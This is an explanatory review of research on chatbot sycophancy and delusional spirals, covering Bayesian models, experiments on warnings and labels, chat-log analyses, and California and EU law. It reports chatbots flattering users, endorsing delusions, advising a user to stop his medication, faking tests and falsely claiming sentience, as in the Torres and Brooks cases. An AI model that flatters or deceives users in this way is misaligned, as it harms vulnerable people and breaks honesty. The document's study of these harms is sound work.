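| Selects true facts | Fewer spirals than with invented facts, but above the baseline from 0.1 | Fewer than for a naive user, but above the baseline from 0.2 |

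The warning made a large difference. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the scale on the chart for warned users goes up to only 1.5%, while the scale on the one for naive users goes up to 60%.

Spirals became rarer at high sycophancy rates because constant agreement shows the user that the chatbot is sycophantic. If a warned user kept saying that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agreed every time, her confidence would never exceed 60%, however long they talked. Each agreement would be slight evidence that vaccines are dangerous, but also evidence that the chatbot agrees with everything. A chatbot that occasionally contradicts her is harder to dismiss, and some of the facts it reports honestly will support the false belief by chance.

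For warned users, the chatbot that selected true facts caused more spirals than the one that invented them. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection leaves fainter statistical traces, so users take longer to detect it. Based on the factors in the table, another reason may be that selected truths still carry information, so a warned user is right to give them more weight than invented facts. If she knows that half the replies are sycophantic, she needs only 15 agreements in a row to pass 99% confidence, compared with 35 when the chatbot invents facts. She will therefore reach high confidence more often within 100 rounds, and she will usually, but not always, be right.

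A warned user's risk is also limited in this model. She has a correct description of the chatbot, so she is well calibrated, and when she is 99% sure of something she is wrong at most one time in 100. Her risk of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she thought possible, is therefore at most about 1%. Even with an impartial chatbot, bad luck with the facts would eventually mislead about 0.8% of users who correctly trusted it.

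In the model, warned users therefore face a small increase in a small risk. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, quoting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is true, but the model's percentages don't estimate how many real users will spiral, because they depend on settings that the researchers chose for plausibility.

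### Bayesian persuasion

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to "Bayesian persuasion", which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011. In their standard example, a prosecutor can get a judge to convict more often even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor's investigations revealed exactly who was guilty, the judge would convict 30 people. The prosecutor instead chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works and correctly concludes that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60.

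The judge hasn't made a reasoning error. She knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, but not which half, because the test doesn't separate them. Similarly, a warned chatbot user may know that half the replies are sycophantic but can't tell which, because a true fact the chatbot picked to please her looks the same as one it picked at random.

The comparison is imperfect because the prosecutor wants convictions, while the chatbot in the model has no preferred belief and follows whatever the user says. The judge is also no worse off with the test than without it, since she could ignore it. Similarly, a user who correctly understands a sycophantic chatbot can expect to do at least as well with it as with no information, though worse than with an impartial one. The argument therefore favors an impartial source, but doesn't imply that a well-informed user should avoid chatbots altogether.

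Cheng and Reshidi (2026) use a different model in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* to argue that how a user checks answers can even give a company a reason to make its chatbot sycophantic. Their company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. Suppose the user expects an answer of 10 and the chatbot's evidence points to 20. A very reliable chatbot would rely on its evidence and might answer 18, while a less reliable one should stay closer to the user's expectation and answer 15. If the user checks all answers equally often, the less reliable chatbot looks more reliable when it exaggerates and answers, for example, 16.

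If she checks surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the incentive can reverse. Checks tend to expose the less reliable chatbot, so it can do better by giving answers closer to what she already believes, such as 13. This happens even though she knows the company's policy and nobody rewards agreement directly. Cheng and Reshidi don't show that companies train chatbots for this reason, but their result suggests a risk in the natural habit of checking only what sounds wrong.

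### How far the model applies to people

The user in the spiral model hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. Outside information would help her, but how much she needs depends on the chatbot. Suppose she is naive and keeps stating the false opinion, and half the replies are sycophantic. With a chatbot that invents facts, every ten replies contain on average four more facts suggesting danger than safety. Ten outside facts of the same quality would contain on average only two more suggesting safety than danger, so she would need two outside facts to offset each reply. With a chatbot that selects true facts, one outside fact for every five replies would be enough.

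One strong piece of evidence, such as a doctor's explanation of a study, could affect a user's belief more than dozens of these weak facts. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model in which a user's belief depends partly on how genuine outside sources are and can switch between two interpretations, one of them delusional.

The simulated user also can't leave, whereas real users can stop after five messages, and most conversations don't contain 100 exchanges about one question. The model counts a spiral even if the user recovers before the end, so it probably overstates how many people would finish the conversation deluded. However, people who enjoy hearing that they are right may keep going longer than people who are being corrected, in which case those who stay longest would be the most at risk.

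The model allows only two possible answers, which keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out much of what happens in real spirals. Few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they live in a simulation. A naive user who began at 1% would need 23 net confirming facts to reach 99%, compared with 12 for someone who began at 50%. She would also nearly always state the true opinion at first, and a sycophantic chatbot would support it. The model is therefore better at explaining how a chatbot could lead someone to the wrong answer on an open question than how a belief that seemed absurd could take hold. In a real conversation, a user can reach an absurd belief through modest steps, each of which seems plausible given the one before.

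The assumed sycophancy rate is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues estimate that 50–70% of replies from leading models are sycophantic, citing a study by Fanous and colleagues. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a rate of 58.2% from the same study, but says that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The second figure may be more relevant to false beliefs, and it is just below the one-in-six threshold. But neither figure measures quite the same thing as the rate in the model, and both come from older chatbots.

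The most important assumption is that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on human robustness. Chandra and colleagues argue that if even she is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that real people are. But she is ideal at drawing conclusions from evidence, which doesn't necessarily make her hard to mislead. Someone who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would never spiral, but would never learn anything from it either. Mercier's evidence that people give others' advice too little weight suggests that many real users are partly like this. The naive user is also ideal only in a narrow sense, because she is certain that the chatbot is impartial and stays certain however often it agrees with her.

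Real people may do much worse than the warned user in the model. She knows how strong each fact is, how a sycophantic reply gets chosen, and how to revise two beliefs at once without error. A person who has only read that chatbots can be sycophantic knows none of this precisely. In the model, even perfect reasoning doesn't remove the risk, but experiments are needed to find out how real people compare.

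### Experiments on selective evidence and advice

Batista and Griffiths tested the effect of selective evidence by giving 557 people a well-known puzzle. Participants saw 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind the numbers. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed participants two more sets of numbers, and they could revise their guess after each one.

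| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No special instructions, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The examples that fitted people's guesses all followed the actual rule too. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the rule and so can't reveal the mistake. Batista and Griffiths also report that the unmodified chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. This is good evidence that selected true examples can keep people from correcting a mistake, as in the model.

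The evidence is weaker on which kind of selection misleads people. The difference in results between examples that fitted people's guesses and examples that contradicted them could be due to chance. More people in the random group left before the end, which may have raised its success rate if those who were struggling left first. Nobody warned the participants that the examples might be selective, so the experiment is evidence only about unwarned users.

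*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply to Chandra and colleagues, and it is more reassuring. It cites their model as a reason for concern about sycophantic advice, then tests how such advice affects decisions. The 1,500 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first.

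The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. But this didn't make people more extreme. The gap between those who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the gap to grow.

A version instructed to be even more sycophantic reduced this benefit, but still did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it, much as the warned user does in the model. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users, which fits this explanation, although frequent users may differ in other ways. The chatbot also raised opposing arguments, so people may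 have learned from it without correcting for flattery.

These results count against the idea that sycophantic advice usually makes people more extreme. They don't rule out rare spirals, because an average over 1,500 people can improve even if a few become much more confident in something false. The tasks were also short and gave participants no reason to return to the same idea for days, as people in the reported cases did.

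### Eugene Torres

Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect their chatbots but continued to spiral. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. After a difficult breakup, he began discussing with it the idea that reality is a computer simulation, according to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Within about a week he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On ChatGPT's advice, he stopped taking sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, took more ketamine and cut himself off from friends and family.

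Torres began to have doubts when ChatGPT's suggestions for getting the $20 he needed to renew his subscription didn't work. He told it to stop "gassing me up" and tell the truth. ChatGPT replied that it had lied to and manipulated him and 12 other people. It then gave him a new mission, to expose the deception, and he believed this too. When the article appeared, he was still talking to ChatGPT and thought it was sentient.

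Torres correctly noticed that the chatbot had misled him, but he asked the same chatbot to explain why. It supported his new suspicion as readily as his old belief. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who studies such conversations, told The New York Times that the chatbot was "still being sycophantic". The model doesn't cover this case, because its warned user reasons about the chatbot privately and never asks the chatbot whether it is sycophantic.

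### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, checked his beliefs much more persistently. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of another New York Times report, describes how a question about pi led to 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT over 21 days. Brooks came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time.

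Those reassurances should have counted for very little. In the model, a naive user would treat 50 agreements as overwhelming evidence, but a warned user with no other evidence would stay below 60% confidence. Brooks more closely resembles the naive user on this point. His conversation contained some disagreement, though apparently not much. According to PPC Land, a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general cites an analysis by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler that found agreement in 86% of exchanges and flattery in 91%.

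Brooks also looked for outside evidence, but much of it wasn't independent. His friends saw what he sent them and became excited too. He wrote to security experts, and when almost nobody answered, ChatGPT told him it was because his findings were so serious. He lacked the expertise to see that ChatGPT had faked some of its tests.

He finally described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which told him the chance that it was true was close to zero. The journalists later gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, and both encouraged the delusion much as ChatGPT had. So Gemini probably helped because it received the whole claim without weeks of build-up, not because it was better at judging such claims. A new conversation with the same chatbot may be less independent than it looks if the chatbot remembers earlier ones.

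Neither case is a good test of whether warnings work. DT Next reports that Brooks did not know chatbots tended to be sycophantic, and The New York Times reports the same about Torres. They had only a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and, later, their own suspicions. Other factors, including Torres's ketamine use and Brooks's cannabis use, may have contributed. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic. Vigilance also partly worked for Brooks, who eventually freed himself by asking a different source.

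### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) later analysed a larger set of conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The set contained 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found the participants through a survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

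About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot described the user or their ideas as very important in 37.5% of its messages and misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. That fits the concern that people don't leave conversations at random, though people who already intended to talk for hours may also be more likely to express affection.

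Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, but they report the share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures include replies that only summarise what the user said, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, and the researchers removed logs without signs of delusion, so it can't show how common spirals are or whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual. The labels are also imprecise, since the language model's labels matched the human majority's on only 77.9% of the messages checked.

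In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 19 people to test whether a delusional message from the user or the chatbot made later delusional messages from either side more likely. A user's message strongly affected the chatbot's next replies, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones.

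This could explain why Brooks's reality checks failed. By the time he asked, the conversation already contained many replies endorsing his theory, and new replies tended to agree with them. But in the model by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot starts afresh with new facts in every round. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects patterns over time but can't prove cause. Something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could have affected the user's messages and, through them, the chatbot's.

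People in a spiral may also be unable to use a warning. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew them. In 40.5% of cases, the reports described a loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognised that something was wrong with their thinking. This sample is also far from representative, and people who never regained insight are unlikely to have reported on themselves.

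Others recognise the problem and keep using the chatbot anyway. One participant studied by Moore and colleagues told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied, but that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". The warned user in the model has no loyalty that would lead her to forgive possible deception, and she changes her mind as soon as the evidence changes.

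## Whether personal vigilance is an adequate safeguard

Torres and Brooks had almost no help staying vigilant. A fairer test of vigilance would give people a clear warning, training, or a tool that makes them stop and think, and then measure whether they become harder to mislead.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest aid is a label that identifies a text as AI-written. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with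 a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. Older readers, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

The experiment shows that people don't discount a text merely because an AI produced it. It doesn't show whether a label helps them resist a bad argument, because the messages relied on evidence and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. A reader who finds an argument sound has little reason to drop it on learning that software wrote it, so the result is only limited evidence against labels.

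A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes gives users a reason to doubt it, but such a warning made little difference in a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 medical students three cases that could each fit either of two diagnoses. After students chose one, they saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. But the students gave this advice only about half the weight that people in similar experiments usually give an adviser, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether warnings help people reject clearly wrong advice.

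Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no warning, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

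The mildest banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the other two groups differed from the group without a banner. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective the chatbot seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
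| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the title suggests. The effect on how objective the chatbot seemed (−0.11) is statistically significant and the effect on feeling in the right (−0.08 or −0.09) is not, but the two effects are nearly the same size. The researchers decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, but the margins of error for feeling in the right reach 0.19 and 0.20, so a useful effect remains possible.

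The warning's effect would still be modest. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied, agreement made people feel 1.04 points more in the right than disapproval did. Even on the most favourable reading, the warning would undo less than a third of that difference.

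The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and validated as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which a warning doesn't change. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who had recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people may think a general warning applies to others. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

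### Warnings about a particular answer

Warnings can work in other settings. Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' labels have reduced people's belief in false content. One difference is that a fact-checker's label marks a particular claim as false, while "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it can't help users tell which ones are wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a user has time to check 100. If a general warning prompts her to check 100 at random, she will find about 5 errors. If the chatbot marks 100 answers as doubtful and these include half of the errors, she will find 25 with the same effort. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments suggest that models have some of the information needed to mark doubtful answers, but only the developer can make the chatbot display it. Flattery would be harder to mark, because a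 chatbot that sides with the user for poor reasons may have no internal sign of doubt to display.

Users can also reduce flattery without detecting it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain. Plain statements produced less sycophancy than those beginning "I believe", and those beginning "I am convinced" produced the most. Models were also less sycophantic when the same belief was written in the third person ("the user believes"). A user could therefore describe a quarrel as if it involved two strangers. This takes little effort, although people who are already convinced of something are the least likely to think of doing it.

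### Reminders and breaks

Reminders that a chatbot is not human are meant to prevent emotional dependence. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that they work. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper from February 2026. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human. They also argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, and that confiding increases closeness. A reminder might therefore strengthen the bond.

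That last step is doubtful. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason either to confide in it or to hold back. Their other concern doesn't depend on users learning anything new, because a reminder can hurt by drawing attention to a painful fact, such as having nobody else to talk to. They warn that in the most extreme case, it could encourage a suicidal person to try to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that one young person who died by suicide had expressed in a final message.

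There is little direct evidence that reminding users a chatbot is not human has either the hoped-for benefit or the feared harm. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner with this reminder didn't detectably change how understood or cared for people felt. But the researchers recruited people who had been in a dispute, not isolated people, and each person had only one short conversation. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

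Advice to seek human help can hurt in a similar way. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a chatbot encouraged one user to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The suggestion was reasonable, but it reminded her of help she couldn't get.

Prompts to take a break don't rely on users noticing how long they have been talking. The nearest evidence comes from short-video apps. In *Can't Stop* (2026), users responded more to ordinary screen-time reminders, and rated them more highly, than to new designs that gradually made scrolling harder. The researchers caution that familiarity may explain part of the difference. People may also behave differently with a chatbot, since ending a chat can feel more like leaving a person than closing a video does.

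When a reminder appears determines which users see it. A common legal standard is one reminder every three hours of continuous use. In the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely, if ever, have appeared. Such a reminder also misses a habit of many short sessions. A display of how many times someone had opened the app that week, and at what hours, would show that habit. Users would not have to rely on memory, but they would still have to decide how much use is too much.

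### Training and forced reflection

Longer training has not made experts immune to bad advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for half of the group, and these physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all of the physicians had taken the course, the trial couldn't measure how much it helped.

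Shorter lessons have also had disappointing results. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a brief literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. They also cite work by Marvel and Ju on "inoculation", or preparing people for a form of influence before they meet it. In that study, warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Likewise, in the experiments on biased writing assistants, warning people beforehand did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

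Another approach changes the task so that people have to think. For example, users may have to enter their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance.

Newer results are mixed. In the income experiment by Cau and Spano, people who improved with AI help did so mainly by adopting the AI's answers, even when they had to make their own prediction first. Cau and Spano cite other experiments in which people who decided first followed more of the AI's predictions, both wrong and right.

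Deciding first may still help by leaving a record. A user who writes down her own answer before asking the chatbot can later count how often she abandoned it. If she also learns which answers were right, she can find out whether switching helped, which she couldn't do by introspection.

Forced reflection takes time, and designers can easily add effort that does no good. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes attempts to slow people down by shaking the text and replacing some nouns with symbols. These mostly got in the way, so the study instead used six designs intended to direct effort toward the task and the user's own reasoning. A user who wants a quick answer may resent even a well-designed pause, so a company that adds one risks losing that user to a competitor that doesn't.

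### Friends, clinicians and automatic detection

Other people can sometimes see what a user can't. A sister may notice cancelled plans or messages sent at four in the morning. But friends see only some of what the user does, especially if she hides her chats, and they can be misled too, as Brooks's friends were. Clinicians have more training but often depend on the patient's own account. Someone who lives alone and talks mainly to a chatbot may have no friend, relative or clinician to notice a problem.

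Chat records contain much of what friends and clinicians don't see. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether openly available language models could find 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance in donated conversations. They compared the models' labels with human annotators' using the F1 score, which combines the share of actual cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. At least one version of the detector performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 behaviours. The best score was 0.957, for claims that the relationship was exclusive. The most widespread behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, scored only 0.700.

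The detectors failed completely on the other two behaviours, returning compulsively to the chatbot and feeling no need to talk to other people. These are among the behaviours closest to dependence, since they involve losing control and letting the chatbot displace relationships. People may never mention them in a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that records of use over time and users' own reports would reveal more. The scores may also overstate how well the detectors work, because Nguyen and colleagues picked the best version separately for each behaviour and the examples of some behaviours came from very few users.

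Outside the study, if few users were dependent, a detector's flags would be less reliable, as would the results of a self-check. If 1% of users were dependent, and a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about 15% of the users it flagged would actually be dependent.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a user is flagged. Asking a wrongly flagged user a question such as "What do you think you should do?" does her very little harm, but cutting off her access or contacting her family could harm her a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

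A detector would also have to read the user's most intimate conversations. A company could keep the results as a profile and use them to make the chatbot more engaging, which could worsen the problem the detector was meant to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible and giving users control over it. A detector that ran on the user's own device and reported only to her would be less invasive, but she could ignore its warnings.

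### Whose responsibility it is

On one view, adults are entitled to judge their own relationships and accept their own risks, as they do when they drink, gamble or stay with an unsuitable partner. Most users seem to come to no serious harm. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of harm in about one in ten conversations, and Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. A restriction that protects a few people may take something valuable from many others. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that calling a relationship over-reliant can impose someone else's idea of how people should seek support, particularly on those with few alternatives.

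This is a good argument against rules that limit what users may choose, but a much weaker one against rules that limit how a company influences their choices. Banning chatbots from pleading with users not to leave would still let people talk to a companion all night. Few people choose a companion for its pleading, and the wellness app Flourish operated without it.

Warmth is a harder case. It can increase attachment, but many users want a warm companion. A rule that made all chatbots colder would take away something they knowingly chose, so paternalism is a serious objection to it.

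A second view is that protection should come from a system's design. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that an AI system should do more than what its user wants at the moment. They define socioaffective alignment by how a system behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with the user, where each influences the other. This influence can change what the user wants. If a chatbot has made someone want its company more, her wanting it is weak evidence that the relationship is good for her.

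Kirk and colleagues identify three tensions designers must manage: between immediate and long-term wellbeing, between influence and autonomy, and between AI companionship and human relationships. They propose using basic psychological needs as a guide. Their proposal is a framework, not a tested method, and it leaves open the hardest question, which is who should decide when a user's long-term wellbeing outweighs what she is asking for. A company that profits from her attention is poorly placed to make that decision.

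The best reason to put the burden on design is that developers can learn things users can't. A developer can randomly assign different versions of a chatbot to thousands of people and compare the results. Because each user sees only one version, nobody in the relationship-seeking trial could have discovered from their own conversations that moderate warmth produced more attachment than high warmth. The developer also controls many of the cues that users would need, such as whether the chatbot expresses doubt or mentions the other side of a quarrel.

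A third view is that personal vigilance should be one safeguard among several, relied on more for checking facts than for noticing attachment. A user can routinely check drug doses against an independent source. She may also be the only person who knows which answers matter, since a chatbot can't tell whether a recipe is for her own dinner or for a guest with an allergy. But she has no similar source to check whether she has become attached to the chatbot.

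That division is sensible, but users still have the most authority over which relationships they value, even though they are poor at detecting dependence. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may need help seeing that he can no longer stop, but it is up to him to decide whether the conversations are worth having. The chatbot's design can help by showing him his pattern of use and letting him leave easily.

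### What an adequate safeguard would require

Vigilance protects a user only if she notices a problem, notices it before it causes serious harm, and then manages to change what she does. A fairly good detection rate therefore doesn't guarantee good protection. In a hypothetical case where 70% of people with a problem notice it, 70% of those notice in time, and 70% of those manage to change, vigilance would protect only about 34% of the people with a problem.

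How much protection is enough depends on the harm. For film recommendations, 34% would be plenty, because a mistake wastes an evening and teaches the user something, but it would be far too little for suicide or a psychotic episode, where the first failure may be fatal. An adequate safeguard must also produce few enough false alarms that people don't ignore useful answers or give up relationships that do them good.

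The standard should also reflect who the users are. Children have less experience of persuasion and can't be expected to supervise a product that adults struggle to supervise. People in crisis may lose the abilities that vigilance requires, including the ability to recognise that something is wrong. A warning depends on the user's judgement, so it is likely to fail when that judgement is impaired. Limits on the chatbot's behaviour work whether or not the user is alert.

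### What the law requires

Some current rules require companies to inform users but leave users to protect themselves, while others restrict how companies design chatbots. The table lists the main rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Rules that inform users | Rules that constrain design |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break | Protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm; measures against sexual content for known minors |
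| California, SB 1119 (main duties from July 2027, for children) | Periodic notice that the chatbot is AI; usage reminders | Time limits; memory and push notifications off by default; measures against flattery, romance and encouraging emotional reliance |
| New York, companion law | Regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | Protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| European Union, AI Act | Article 50: people must know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Article 5: ban on certain harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people |

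SB 243 relies heavily on informing users. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, also lets people injured by a company's violation of the law sue for at least $1,000 per violation (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). An earlier version would have done more to constrain design. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against chatbots that encourage more use. It would also have extended the three-hour reminders to adults. The final law contains none of these requirements.

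Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom objected that the bill could in effect ban young people from using companion chatbots.

A year later, in September 2026, he signed SB 1119, which goes much further toward constraining design, along with other bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Unless a parent changes the settings, a child will be able to use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious,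 discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest or praising a child excessively. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the break reminders. California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. Its new duties don't start until July 1, so companies may have no duty under either law to remind children to take breaks during the first half of 2027.

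Research on adults suggests that some of the new limits will only partly work. People in the relationship-seeking trial became attached while talking for only five to ten minutes a day, far below the one-hour cap. The rule on excessive praise would cover effusive compliments, but Cheng and colleagues found that replies that took the user's side were just as influential in a neutral tone as in a warm one. The rule against discouraging breaks clearly covers a chatbot that begs a child to stay, but it may not cover one that hints it has one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people talking longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

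Adults get much less protection. SB 1119's design limits apply to them only if a company chooses to treat everyone as a child instead of determining users' ages. New York's reminders apply to adults, but according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee article, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that state's law may not work.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act protects adults as well as children, but its threshold is high. It covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones only if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A hint that keeps someone chatting for another minute probably falls short. Sycophancy that emerged unintentionally from training is also hard to describe as "purposefully" manipulative. The Act also requires labels on AI-generated content, as Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated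 Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes, but labels of this kind had no detectable effect on persuasion in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

### What companies do

O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies have been dropping medical disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, told O'Donnell that this may be a way to win users' trust, since people who see no disclaimer will worry less about false medical advice. The trial by Kıyak and colleagues suggests that a general disclaimer might not have changed much, but its participants were medical students who already distrusted ChatGPT. Patients with no medical training might benefit more from one.

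Changing the models could protect users better than disclaimers do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could present several perspectives on a conflict, or ask questions before taking a side. They did not test either idea. Both would leave users with less flattery to detect, although a chatbot could still choose questions that lead users toward the answers they want.

Companies can test such changes on their own users, but outsiders will see little of the results. California's SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits, with the first due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Companies only have to publish a high-level summary of each audit. The state's attorney general can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential.
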